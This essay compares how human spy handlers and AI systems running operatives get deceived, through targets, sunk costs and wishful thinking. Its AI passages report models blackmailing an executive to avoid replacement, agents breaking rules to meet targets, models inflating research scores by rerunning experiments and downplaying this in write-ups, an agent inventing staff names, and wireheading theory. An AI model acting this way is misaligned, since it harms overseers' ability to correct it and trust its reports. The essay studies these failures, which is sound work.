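A service can create the same problem by counting recruits. Reuel Marc Gerecht, a former CIA handler, writes in *A New Clandestine Service* that an officer's annual performance report at the agency had to show recruitments or progress towards them, and that a high count was the surest way to rapid promotion. Officers therefore made what he calls "cheap recruitments", signing up people with little access to secrets. He recalls a senior officer in the Africa division asking whether a junior one had really needed 20 recruits in a first year in a small, poor country, when five or six would have been enough.

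Gerecht's favourite example is an Iraqi hotel clerk whom the CIA recruited in Europe during the first Gulf War. The agency listed the clerk as someone who could reach Iraqi officials, but the clerk seemed to meet only American and European backpackers. The officer responsible received a commendation and a cash bonus.

The clerk may have been honest but useless, and other such recruits need not be double agents or fabricators either. But a service that rewards officers for listing recruits gives them little reason to check whether a recruit is useful, and even less to check whether the recruit is deceiving the service.

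The CIA denied that numbers decided promotions or that its officers recruited agents of little value. After Gerecht first published the criticism in 1998, some senior officials conceded off the record that exaggeration and fraud in recruitment had been a problem, but said things had changed. Gerecht replied that serving officers told him the problem was "alive and well". The officials' concession suggests the practice existed, but it is hard to tell how common it was, because Gerecht is a severe critic and relies on many unnamed colleagues.

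James Woolsey, who directed the CIA in the early 1990s, tried to make its clandestine branch review the quality of its operatives. According to Gerecht, senior managers and ordinary officers quickly weakened the new standards. About a tenth of the officers had always made nine-tenths of the recruitments, and this tenth became the leaders of the branch. The leaders who would have had to enforce stricter standards had therefore risen under the old ones.

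### When the handler and the sponsor are one

An AI system that both ran an operative and judged their reports would face the service's calculation in the earlier example, not the handler's. It would lose 1 unit on average by trusting the operative, and it would earn no separate credit for retaining them.

Career stakes may also make people careful. A handler who fears disgrace has a reason to check an operative before vouching for them, and an AI with nothing to lose might not bother. Rival officers may also gain by exposing each other's sources. The British side of the double-cross system shows how careful people can be when they will bear the blame. Any message to the Germans might have got people killed, and senior officers had to approve each one in writing and take responsibility for it. Masterman concluded that they had been too cautious.

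Once a handler has vouched for an operative, fear of blame can instead give the handler a strong reason to prevent a test of whether the operative is genuine. Suppose that in the earlier example the service could run a test that always reveals the truth. Without the test, its best choice is to drop the operative and gain nothing. With the test, it would keep only a genuine operative and gain 0.6 units on average (0.6 × 1), so it should be willing to pay up to 0.6 units for the test. The handler expects to gain 0.6 units without the test but lose 3.4 with it (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10).

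An AI sponsor that bore the whole loss would want the test both before and after it came to trust the operative, because it would care about what really happened. Having no career would not be enough to make it care, since a system that cared only about finishing its assignments might have no reason to check.

### Delegation, targets and the threat of replacement

A sponsor with hundreds of operatives might assign each one to a separate AI agent. If it judged the AI agents by results, it would be in the position of the CIA in Gerecht's account, even if the AI agents had no desire for promotion. Suppose the sponsor tries two sets of instructions on 100 tasks each. Under one set, an AI agent checks every claim of success and accepts 50. Under the other, it believes the operatives without checking and accepts 80. If the sponsor keeps the set that yields more accepted claims, it will choose the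 one that makes its AI agents easier to deceive.

The sponsor could avoid this by judging its AI agents only on tasks whose results it had checked through an independent channel, though it would need enough of these checks to judge by. Unlike Woolsey, it could also replace every agent's instructions at once, without having to persuade a generation of managers.

An AI sponsor may also have people above it who can replace it or shut it down. If it expects them to do so when its network turns out to be false, it has a position to protect, much as Kühlenthal did. A system trying to complete a task has a reason to avoid being replaced if that would stop it from finishing, even if it has no feelings about its future.

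Experiments show that such pressures can change how AI models behave. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which 16 models from several developers had access to email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair. They did not do so in a control version without the planned replacement or any conflict with the model's goals. The scenario was deliberately contrived, and it tested blackmail rather than honesty about results.

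Miles Li and colleagues came closer to the handler's problem in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). They gave 12 models tasks with a performance target, in settings where breaking a rule could help to meet it. Depending on the model, such violations occurred in 1.3% to 71.4% of cases. So a target can give some models a motive like a handler's, but the effect varies widely between models. Neither experiment asked a model to judge whether a human operative was lying. A prompt can also give a model a fictional career, as one investment experiment did.

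The people in charge could weaken the motive by promising not to replace a system for reporting that one of its operatives was false. The system would have to believe the promise, and they would have to keep it even after a damaging failure. Otherwise an opponent could exploit the system's position, as the British exploited the Abwehr's, by learning which results kept the system from being replaced and having doubled operatives supply them.

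## Sunk costs

A handler with no promotion at stake may still hold on to an operative because of the years and money already spent on them. Economists call such spending a sunk cost, since no later choice can recover it. The sunk-cost error is to let it influence a decision that can only affect the future. When the error leads someone to put more into a failing course of action, psychologists call this escalation of commitment. An AI sponsor might avoid both, since it would not necessarily feel that letting an operative go would waste its earlier effort.

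### When it is right to keep a doubtful operative

Sensible persistence can look just like the sunk cost fallacy. A trained operative who already has access to a ministry is hard to replace, and that is a good reason to tolerate some doubt.

Suppose a sponsor has spent 10 units on an operative and now thinks there is a 30% chance that the operative is false. The 10 units are spent whether the sponsor keeps or replaces the operative, so they shouldn't affect the choice. A genuine operative would bring 4 units of future benefit and a false one would do 6 units of harm, so keeping this one is worth 1 unit on average (0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6). A new operative would have only a 10% chance of being false and would be worth 3 units (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6), minus the cost of finding and training them. If that cost is 3 units, a replacement is worth nothing overall, and the sponsor should keep the current operative.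 If the cost is 1 unit, a replacement is worth 2 units, and the sponsor should switch.

If the chance that the operative is false rises to 50%, keeping them loses 1 unit on average (0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6), so the sponsor should let them go even if it cannot replace them. If it keeps them because the 10 units already spent would otherwise be wasted, it makes the sunk-cost error.

The test is to change the 10 units to zero or 100 and leave everything else the same. If the decision changes, past spending is influencing it. A human handler can't forget what an operative cost, but developers could run an AI sponsor twice on the same file, with the costs deleted from one copy. They would have to keep the operative's record in both copies, because past reports are evidence about the future and past payments mostly are not. Both copies would also have to include any drawbacks of ending the relationship,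 such as the risk that a dismissed operative talks to the police.

A handler who keeps a bad operative to protect their own career is not committing the sunk cost fallacy, because they are trying to avoid future disgrace.

### How strong the error is in people

The organisational psychologist Barry Staw ran the classic experiment in 1976. Business students played a financial executive who gave $10 million of research money to one of a company's two divisions, learned how that division had done, and then split another $20 million between the two. For other students, a predecessor had made the first choice. Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million of the new money, more than any other group. When a predecessor had picked the division that did badly, students gave it about $9.4 million. The first $10 million was gone in both cases, so the difference came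 from being responsible for the loss.

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested how money already spent affects decisions. They asked people whether a company should spend its last $1 million of research funds on a plane that radar could not detect, although a rival was already selling a better one. When the project was 90% complete, 85% said yes. When it had not yet started, 17% did. In a field experiment, they randomly varied the price of theatre season tickets. People who had paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season than those who had paid less, but the difference then faded.

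Later work supports the effect but suggests it is less dependable. Sleesman and colleagues combined 166 samples in a 2012 meta-analysis and found that escalation depends on many things besides money spent, including social pressure and the organisation around the decision. In 2014 the Many Labs replication project asked more than 6,000 people whether they would go to a football match in freezing weather. Those who imagined having paid for the ticket were slightly keener to go than those who imagined getting it free. Friedman and colleagues (2007) had people hunt for treasure in a computer game and found only small and inconsistent effects. Using a handler that doesn't make this error would therefore help in some cases and make little difference in others.

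### The army in the forest

In the summer of 1944 a Soviet offensive destroyed much of Germany's Army Group Centre. Soviet troops captured Lieutenant Colonel Heinrich Scherhorn near Minsk on 9 July. On 18 August German intelligence received a radio message from Alexander Demyanov, a Soviet agent it believed was working for Germany. According to Ridley's *The Secret War Between Hitler and Stalin*, the message reported that a large German unit was hiding in the forests near Berezino, with many wounded and too little food and ammunition to break out. The unit did not exist, and Scherhorn, now cooperating with his captors, posed as its commander.

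Germany kept supplying this unit into 1945. Zimmer, drawing on the former CIA counterintelligence specialist Robert Stephan, counts 39 flights, 225 packs of cargo, 13 radio sets and more than two million roubles. The Soviets also captured 25 German agents and intelligence officers. Hitler promoted Scherhorn to colonel and gave him the Knight's Cross.

Although the Germans' persistence looks like a sunk-cost error, sunk costs cannot explain why they began, because they had sent nothing yet. They also had some reason to believe the story. Weapons and Warfare's *Heinrich Gerhard Scherhorn* reprints the memoir of Otto Skorzeny, the commando officer who led the rescue attempt. Skorzeny says that German soldiers who returned to their own lines had confirmed Demyanov's report. Stephan's explanation, which Zimmer quotes, is that the German sense of duty and the value of rescuing 2,500 men outweighed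 the suspicions. Ridley similarly says that Army Group Centre was never entirely convinced but could not risk abandoning the men.

Doubt alone need not have stopped them. Suppose an officer gave the unit a one in five chance of being real and, if real, a one in ten chance of getting home with German help. Supplying it would then save 50 men on average (2,500 × 0.2 × 0.1). If it was a trap, the Germans would lose about 25 agents and officers, or 20 on average (25 × 0.8), plus aircraft fuel and supplies. These odds are invented, but they show that a sponsor ignoring what it had already committed could still have chosen to continue.

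The checks also seemed to confirm the story. Skorzeny dropped four teams to look for the unit. After days of silence, the second team sent the correct password and a secret codeword meant to show that its radio operator was not a prisoner. The next evening Scherhorn himself spoke over the radio. Ridley adds that Skorzeny suspected foul play and sent eight other agents unconnected to the rescue, and that the Soviets caught all eight and forced them to join the deception. An AI sponsor would have received the same codeword and voice transmission.

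Past investment may have mattered more towards the end. By November the imaginary column's reported progress was only 30 to 40 kilometres a week, and Skorzeny recalls that people who knew the country saw very little chance of its return. Yet he was furious when his superiors refused him more petrol at the end of February. Also in February, Reinhard Gehlen, the intelligence chief who had relied on Kauder's network, took over the operation and declared it a matter of prestige. This is closer to escalation, although Gehlen also had a reputation to protect. Hope and duty explain the first months better than sunk cost does, and the operation probably continued through the last months for several reasons.

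The deception also made the resources already sent a reason to send more. Each team that Skorzeny dropped and then heard from by radio gave him more people to rescue. One of his own men supposedly led half of the column, and Skorzeny had sent him news of a promotion and a medal. A correct calculation would include these men, because their rescue still lay in the future. A sponsor that ignores sunk costs can therefore keep sending resources into a trap if the opponent persuades it that what it has already sent can still be saved.

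### An AI model with money to invest

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave Staw's problem and three variations of it to OpenAI's o4-mini, in 6,500 trials. In the first study, the model usually did the opposite of what Staw's students had done. When it had chosen a division that then did badly, it gave that division an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million. When its chosen division had done well, it gave $14.41 million. When it had inherited the choice, it gave $5.18 million after a bad result and $14.19 million after a good one. Responsibility for the choice therefore slightly reduced the amount the model gave a failing division. The prompt may have encouraged this, since the responsible model was told that its job depended on sound judgement.

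The model seems to have followed recent results, which is sensible when a division's accounts are honest. But with a doubled operative, the opponent decides what the results look like. A sponsor that tripled its support after every run of success would quickly abandon a failing operative, but it would also generously reward material the opponent supplied to build up the operative's credibility.

In the second study, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment alone. In 500 trials after losses, the model never endorsed a plan to invest more in the same division. But it also endorsed such a plan only 5.6% of the time after gains, when the case for it was much stronger. After losses, it backed a move to the other division in only 12.6% of trials. The zero rate after losses may partly reflect a tendency to reject whatever the vice-president proposed after a bad result.

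In the third study, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing investment. They escalated in 46.2% of 249 trials when one decided and the other advised, and in 99.2% of 251 trials when they decided as equals. A second model of equal rank is therefore not an obvious safeguard. The published figures for how much money the pairs moved are inconsistent, so the size of the escalation is less certain than its frequency.

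In the last study, the model played a finance executive who had championed a now-declining division for more than 20 years. The executive's stock options depended on the division, their job was insecure, and they were going through a divorce with a child's college fees to pay. Across 2,000 trials, the model gave the division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget.

This is weaker evidence of a sunk-cost error than it looks. Barkett and colleagues did not test a version without the 20 years of commitment, so they could compare the result only with an even split. An executive whose wealth depends on a division may have a selfish reason to fund it, regardless of what they have already put into it. The model may also have simply played the character it was given.

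An experiment on another model makes role-play more plausible. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran well-known psychology experiments on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, sometimes telling it which experiment it was in. In a test of conformity, the model never followed a group that gave an obviously wrong answer unless the prompt named the experiment, and then it did so in 83% of trials. So a model can act out a human weakness when prompted to, and an AI sponsor told to behave like a loyal old spymaster might act out the sunk-cost bias.

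Sunk costs, by contrast, barely affected the model. Bose described failing projects to it with and without a sentence about earlier investment. Adding that sentence changed how often the model chose to continue by less than two percentage points under every label, setting and personality, compared with about 35 points in people. But the descriptions made the right answer easy by stating that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would be more cost-effective. A sponsor that doubts an operative has to work that out for itself.

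Warnings in the prompt may not help a model that does make such errors. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three older models on a group of judgement biases that included sunk cost. Prompts meant to counter these biases lowered accuracy by 4.4%. That figure covers the whole group, so it does not show whether the warnings made the sunk-cost error itself worse.

### When the wasted effort is the model's own

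These experiments describe an investment in a paragraph or two, but a sponsor that had run an operative for months would have a long record of its own work. People get stuck in such situations, and so does at least one model. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a game in which players should sometimes abandon one goal for a better one. People stay with the old goal for too long, and Qwen3 32B had a similar bias. It also completed fewer goals than people did, possibly because it chose worse goals after giving up the old ones.

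Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested newer models on searches through small collections of invented documents. One question asked which organisation the curator of a fictional event had founded. The model could find the answer by following documents about the event's delegation, but not those about its organising committee. The researchers inserted ten fabricated searches about the committee into the model's own history and told it to continue. A control history of the same length contained ten searches for irrelevant documents.

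With the control history, eight of nine models moved to the productive trail at some point in every trial. With the dead-end history, the share of trials in which models moved fell by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points for seven of the nine, fell by 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next, and did not change for MiniMax M2.5. Claude Opus 5's share fell by 15 points, about twice the drop for the less capable Claude Sonnet 5. Every model except Qwen3-Next still moved to the productive trail in more than four-fifths of the trials with the dead-end history.

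In a separate comparison, Xiao and Yu told the models that the earlier work was either their own or a previous assistant's, and detected no difference. In Staw's result, by contrast, responsibility for the loss was the deciding factor. The models seem to have followed the record in front of them, with no sign that they were defending a choice. If so, a new AI sponsor that inherited the old one's notes might be just as slow to change course. New Abwehr officers could assess GARBO without a stake in him, but replacing a model with a fresh copy would help less if the copy read the same misleading file in the same way.

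Xiao and Yu also tried a version with nothing fabricated. The model did its own searching, but the results of the first five searches favoured the dead end. In trials where the model then searched freely, nine of the ten models changed course at least 77% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 49% of the time. Many trials ended before the model made a free search, and there was no control group, so this is only a hint that real effort makes models less reluctant to change course than the fabricated record suggests. The searches also involved far less effort than working with an operative for five years.

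Models can persist for reasons that have little to do with past effort. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a search tool that sometimes stopped returning anything relevant. Some persistence was reasonable, since the tool could recover. When asked, the models called results from a broken tool useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet five of the seven rarely stopped to answer after five useless results in a row, doing so on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped to answer on one question out of 284, although it got 114 right when the researchers forced it to answer at that point.

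In the models whose stopping behaviour the researchers could analyse in detail, a longer run of useless results did not make stopping more likely. An AI sponsor with the same habit might note month after month that an operative's reports were worthless and still pay for them. Telling the models about a budget mostly made them search until it ran out, and putting a stopping rule in the prompt worked only in part. Having the surrounding software remove the search tool after five useless results in a row did work. Developers could stop payments to an operative in the same way, but an opponent who learned of the rule could have the operative send one useful report after every four useless ones to reset the count.

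AI systems can also give up too soon. *Agon* (2026), which describes an automated research system, reports that such systems tend to drop an idea after a single negative result, although a bug in the experiment is often the more likely explanation. This is the developers' observation, not the result of a controlled test. A sponsor with this habit would dismiss operatives at their first admitted failure and keep only those with perfect records, most of whom were fabricators in the earlier example of 100 operatives.

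## Wishful thinking and the need for operatives to succeed

A handler with no promotion at stake and nothing invested in an operative may still believe false reports because they are what the handler hoped to hear. An AI sponsor might have no such hopes. But it could do nothing physical without its operatives, so it would need them to succeed, and that need might affect its judgement much as hope affects a handler's.

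### Wanting a conclusion and assuming one

Psychologists call the handler's error motivated reasoning. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished two kinds of goal that shape how people think. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer. "Motivated reasoning" usually refers to the second case.

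Kunda argues that people search their memories for facts and rules that favour the conclusion they want, and adopt it only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They feel objective because they don't notice that they would have recalled different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion. A handler who wants an operative to be genuine may remember three reports that checked out and forget a meeting that nobody could explain. The handler still needs some evidence to support the belief, and the service behind a doubled operative can supply plenty of it.

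Wanting to be accurate can reduce bias. Kunda describes experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgements to others were less prone to several biases, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. A handler who learns of a review only after years of friendly meetings may therefore benefit little from it.

It is hard to prove that a wish caused a belief. Critics in the 1970s pointed out that people might reach flattering conclusions simply because these fitted what they already believed. If so, an AI with the same prior beliefs as a handler would make the same mistake without wanting anything.

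Optimism is a general expectation that things will go well. A handler may be optimistic about new operatives because most of the earlier ones worked out, and this can be sound reasoning. One way to tell optimism from wishful thinking is to change what the person stands to gain while keeping the evidence the same, which should change only a wishful thinker's estimate.

A sponsor can also act as if an operative were genuine without believing it, which philosophers call acceptance. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, gives the example of a lawyer who thinks a client is guilty but takes the client's innocence as a premise in court. Beliefs form more or less automatically in response to evidence, whereas people choose what to accept, and may accept something in one setting but not in another. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical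 pressures can make such acceptance reasonable. A handler may treat a volunteer as genuine for the next meeting while thinking there is only an even chance that he is.

### GTPROLOGUE

In June 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold the KGB, the Soviet security service, the identities of more than a dozen people secretly working for the United States. Over the next two years the CIA learned that it had lost them, but not why. The KGB wanted the CIA to believe any explanation except a traitor inside the agency. Orleans (2025), in *Beautiful in Another Context*, reconstructs from public sources how the KGB used its officer Aleksandr Zhomov to mislead the CIA.

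Zhomov supervised the teams that followed CIA officers around Moscow. In May 1987 he approached Jack Downing, the agency's Moscow chief, on the night train to Leningrad and handed him documents and an offer to spy. The CIA gave him the codename GTPROLOGUE. Zhomov dictated how they would stay in contact. Every Friday night, Downing was to park at one of several restaurants or cinemas and leave the car unlocked, and Zhomov would take messages from Downing's briefcase and leave new documents there. This gave Downing no chance to question him at length.

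His early material was impressive. He warned that the KGB was about to send a series of false volunteers to the Americans, and for several months it did. He also supplied a complete and accurate list of the sources the CIA had lost in 1985 and 1986. He attributed all the losses to brilliant Soviet surveillance and clumsy American methods.

The CIA's officers also had a mistaken rule about the KGB. A 1971 study by one of them, Burton Gerber, had found no case in which the KGB had used a staff officer as a false volunteer, presumably because a staff officer who really defected would do too much damage. Many of Gerber's colleagues treated this as a rule, and Orleans thinks Ames probably told the KGB about it. An AI sponsor that learned about the KGB from the CIA's files would have learned the same rule, and could have applied it to Zhomov without any wishful thinking.

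Gerber, who by 1987 ran the CIA's Soviet division, was suspicious from the start. He and his deputy decided to run Zhomov without being convinced he was genuine, because he would be valuable if he was, and if he was false his reports would show what the KGB wanted the CIA to think. By April 1990 the five people at headquarters cleared for the case were taking informal votes after each exchange with him, and a majority judged him genuine in only about half of the votes.

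But treating him as genuine caused problems even for people who doubted him. To protect him, the CIA kept running the false volunteers he had warned about, which took up most of the Moscow station's time. His information apparently also led the agency to discard reports from another Russian volunteer who was not under KGB control. In 1990 the CIA sent its supposed agent an altered American passport and a plan to escape through Estonia to Helsinki. He never arrived, and the station's next chief then saw him openly working with the surveillance team.

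Orleans suggests that "the hunger", officers' desire for a spectacular success, may explain why they did not press him harder. The evidence that hope influenced them is indirect. Counterintelligence officers wanted to send him questions designed to test his loyalty, and some of the division's leaders resisted because sharp questions might anger him. His answers to the questions that did reach him were vague or improbable. He said he was saving his best information until he was safely out of the country, but never asked when that would be.

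Fear of offending a valuable source can be reasonable only if the sponsor already trusts the source. Suppose a sharp question would drive away a genuine operative 10% of the time and expose a false one half the time, and that a genuine operative is worth 4 units while a false one does 4 units of harm. The sponsor should then ask the question unless it is already more than about 83% sure that the operative is genuine. On these figures, officers as divided as the five at headquarters should have asked. An AI sponsor could do this calculation and might have pressed Zhomov sooner, though he could still have blamed his poor answers on the danger of his position.

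### Khost

Humam al-Balawi, the bomber who killed seven CIA officers and contractors in Afghanistan in 2009, was a Jordanian doctor who wrote jihadist essays online. Jordanian intelligence detained him early that year, and he then agreed to go to Pakistan and spy on al-Qaeda. He sent back a video of himself with a senior member of the group. Later he reported that he was treating Ayman al-Zawahiri, its second-in-command, whom the United States had been hunting for years. On 30 December he came to a CIA base at Khost to meet the agency's officers for the first time. Nobody searched him at the gate. The bomb he set off among the people gathered to greet him also killed his Jordanian handler and an Afghan driver.

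Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, announced the results of the agency's review in October 2010. A Jordanian officer had warned a CIA officer in Amman weeks before the meeting that Balawi might be working for al-Qaeda. The CIA officer suspected the warning came from rivalry among the Jordanians and did not pass it on. The review found failures in vetting, security and communication across several parts of the agency and did not single out one person. Panetta said the mission's importance may also have clouded people's judgement.

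Hope plausibly explains why nobody searched him. It explains the lost warning less well, since the officers at Khost could not weigh something they had never received. An AI sponsor that collected every message in one place would at least have had the warning. It might still have discounted it, as the officer in Amman did, because officers in rival camps do sometimes disparage each other's sources.

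### Why a planner would want the truth

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) gives a general reason to expect an advanced AI to avoid wishful thinking. A system with a goal chooses the actions it expects to achieve that goal. False beliefs tend to make it choose worse actions, so it has a reason to correct its errors whatever its goal may be. It also has a reason to protect whatever it uses to measure success. If a sponsor wants an operative to install a generator and believes a false report that the job is done, the sponsor will have no power when it needs it.

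This reason is stronger when there are opponents, because adversaries look for irrational habits and exploit them, as Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) points out. Competition creates pressure to fix a fault only while somebody is exploiting it, but a system that could examine and rewrite itself would look for every possible fault and remove those it could fix without using too many resources. A human handler can't remove their desire for good news in this way.

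Omohundro relies on a theorem from economics. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. They could travel in circles forever, paying for each trip and never ending up better off. To avoid such losses, an agent has to act as if it gave every outcome a value and every possibility a probability, updated the probabilities with Bayes' rule, and chose the action with the best expected result.

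An agent can do all this and still be wrong about the world, like the sponsor in the earlier example, which did its arithmetic correctly but had the wrong model of its opponent. Omohundro's argument is therefore a reason to expect less wishful thinking, but it does not guarantee true beliefs. It also applies most directly to systems that redesign themselves. A model that cannot alter its own training may be unable to remove a bias that its developers trained into it.

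The argument also depends on what the AI's goal is about. Omohundro describes a chess program that counts its wins. Changing the count achieves nothing if the program's goal is to win actual games, but if its goal is to make the count as large as possible, it can stop playing chess and simply raise the count. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains pressed a lever instead of eating.

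### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau worked out which kinds of AI would deceive themselves if they could. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an AI alter its observations before they reach it, and compared four idealised AI designs that differ only in what they try to maximise.

A reinforcement-learning agent tries to get as much reward as possible, and the reward arrives as part of what it observes. It can therefore set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to the box being real, and r the average reward it would get without using it. The box is worth at least P. If the box is real, honest work earns r, and if it isn't, honest work earns at most 1, so honest work is worth at most P × r + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

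P > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work earns half the maximum reward, the agent switches by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

A goal-seeking agent tries to reach a goal that its designers defined by what it observes, so it can have the box show it the shortest series of observations that counts as success, if this is quicker than doing the work. A prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its observations correctly, so it makes the box produce monotonous ones. Only a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to learn about its surroundings, has a reason to avoid using the box constantly, because it learns little from observations it has written itself.

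The reinforcement-learning agent can alter the reward without changing anything else it sees, so it need not believe anything false. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their view of the world, which leaves them unable to see what is really happening.

An AI sponsor could get the same result as tampering with its own sensors by hiring people whose reports it liked. If it wanted only a high count of reported successes, it would do better with the fabricators in the earlier example than with the genuine operatives, even if it knew that the fabricators did nothing. An opponent could therefore satisfy it as easily as a credulous sponsor, even without deceiving it.

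| What the sponsor is trying to maximise | The operative it would prefer | Its reason to check good news |
|---|---|---|
| Reported successes | One who always reports success | None |
| Correct predictions of the reports | One whose reports never vary | None |
| Knowledge | One whose reports teach it something | Checking may teach it more |
| Tasks done in the world | One who does the work | A false report leaves the task undone |

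A sponsor with the last of these goals would care about the truth, but it could judge what was true only from its own model of the world. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends defining an AI's goals in terms of its model of its surroundings, as a natural way to avoid wireheading, but acknowledges that the model must be accurate. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. Similarly, a good enough photograph can fool a sponsor that sincerely wants the generator installed.

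Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose surroundings could rewrite their code and so, in effect, kill them. Under certain conditions, a reinforcement-learning agent's best strategy was to fix its reward at the maximum and devote itself to survival, which required it to keep watching the real world for threats. A sponsor of this kind might accept any favorable report about its assignments but carefully examine any report that someone was about to shut down its servers.

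### From ideal agents to trained models

Ring and Orseau's agents are mathematical ideals that no real computer could fully run. They search through all possible futures, and they have already learned that the delusion box exists. A language model is very different. Its developers first train it to predict text and then often use reinforcement learning, in which they score its answers and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more common. Once in use, the model usually receives no reward. It may never have learned to aim for reward, just as a dog that learned a trick for biscuits may go on doing it without them.

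The theory therefore does not show that a language model would seek out pleasing reports, but it is a reason to examine what the model's training rewarded. If training rewarded a sponsor for the successes its operatives reported, the sponsor could become easier to deceive, even if it never thought about the score. Counting accepted claims had this effect in the earlier example of AI agents.

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) tested what happens when a model's training conflicts with later instructions. They used reinforcement learning to give a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, five tendencies, such as complying with harmful requests or preferring a gamble to a safe option. They then gave it written principles requiring the opposite and had it reason before answering.

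As training went on, the model broke the principles more often and increasingly twisted them in its reasoning to justify what it had learned to do. In one case it argued that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry enough to fight racism. Models trained to prefer safe options found reasons to recommend those options when the principles called for risk, and models trained to take risks did the reverse. This resembles Kunda's account, since the models fitted their arguments to a fixed conclusion.

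Another AI model rated, on a five-point scale, how motivated the reasoning was. One of the researchers independently rated 50 of the examples, and 46 of those ratings were within one point of the model's. The main test asked the model being tested for its answer before it worked through the principles, which may have encouraged it to defend that answer. When Howe and Carroll instead told it simply to follow the principles, motivated reasoning still usually increased, though less steadily.

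The model was rationalising choices between options, not deciding whether someone was lying to it. Even so, if developers had trained a sponsor to keep its operatives working and later told it to drop anyone with a suspicious record, it might start to find innocent explanations for every such record.

### Overstated results

A sponsor may also knowingly overstate its results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, an article from the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a method for training AI models. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised processors. The article compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

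Both models reported better results than this. When they stopped making progress, they deliberately exploited the optimizer's curse by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Their records show they recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was running them "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Its final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that those methods had little effect or drew on existing work.

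Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. But the models had recognised the inflation as they worked, so wishful thinking is not the most likely explanation. A sponsor that behaved this way might judge an operative correctly and still give its superiors a flattering account. If it kept the summary and discarded its working, it could also mislead the next copy of the model, which would have no reason to doubt the reported success.

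Deployed AI systems have also made up information when their own reasoning indicated that they didn't have it. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes a vending-machine agent, running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b model, that had invented a pricing team. When a customer asked for the team members' names, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had no actual names to give, then supplied four.

Another of the company's agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, seems to have been more confused about how well it was doing. It announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It sold another customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and then let that customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Its messages to customers began with scores out of ten for trust and business, which a customer had asked it to include, and ended without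 any warnings about money.

When somebody asked whether the offer was financially sound, the agent sent Andon Labs an urgent alert. It first listed "massive customer loyalty and trust" as a result, citing its own scores as evidence. It then listed the $1,000, which it described as a major injection of cash, and only after that reported costs of about $493,345 against $40 of revenue. It asked for guidance and later cancelled orders.

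The agent had found something like a delusion box, since it could award itself high scores whatever happened to the business. But it reported the disastrous figures once someone raised the question, and a system biased toward a pleasant belief might have left them out. Poor arithmetic and eagerness to please customers could explain much of the rest. The model dates from 2025, and newer ones may not make such crude mistakes. Andon Labs found that reminding its agents about profit and asking whether a plan was feasible often helped them recover, but a sponsor working alone would have to prompt itself in the same way.

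### When there is nobody else to send

Even a sponsor that cared about the truth and had no preference about what it turned out to be would depend on its operatives. Handlers normally try to make their operatives depend on them. Orleans notes that this was reversed in the GTPROLOGUE case, because the CIA needed Zhomov and had no useful way to pressure him. An AI sponsor without trusted people of its own would be in the same position with nearly everyone it hired.

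Suppose a sponsor's only operative reports that a road is clear, and the sponsor thinks there is a 40% chance that this is true. Sending a delivery gains 5 units if the road is clear and loses 2 if it isn't, so the sponsor should send it, for an average gain of 0.8 units (0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2). If a second, reliable operative could check the road for half a unit, the sponsor should have it checked first and send the delivery only if it is clear, for an average gain of 1.5 units (0.4 × 5 − 0.5). The lack of a second operative changes what the sponsor should do, but the chance that the road is clear is 40% either way.

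Dependence becomes a bias if it changes that 40% estimate. If the sponsor's need for a clear road leads it to put the chance at 80%, it will accept a possible loss of up to 20 units for the same gain, although the true odds justify only about 3.3. It will also see less reason to take precautions.

The meeting at Khost may have been a reasonable gamble, since nobody else was offering the CIA a way to reach Zawahiri and even a modest chance might have been worth some risk. But a search at the gate would have greatly reduced the possible loss, though it might have offended a guest. Someone who merely accepted that Balawi was genuine would still have had good reason to search him. Skipping the search made sense only for someone who was nearly certain of him, or who thought he would refuse to come if searched.

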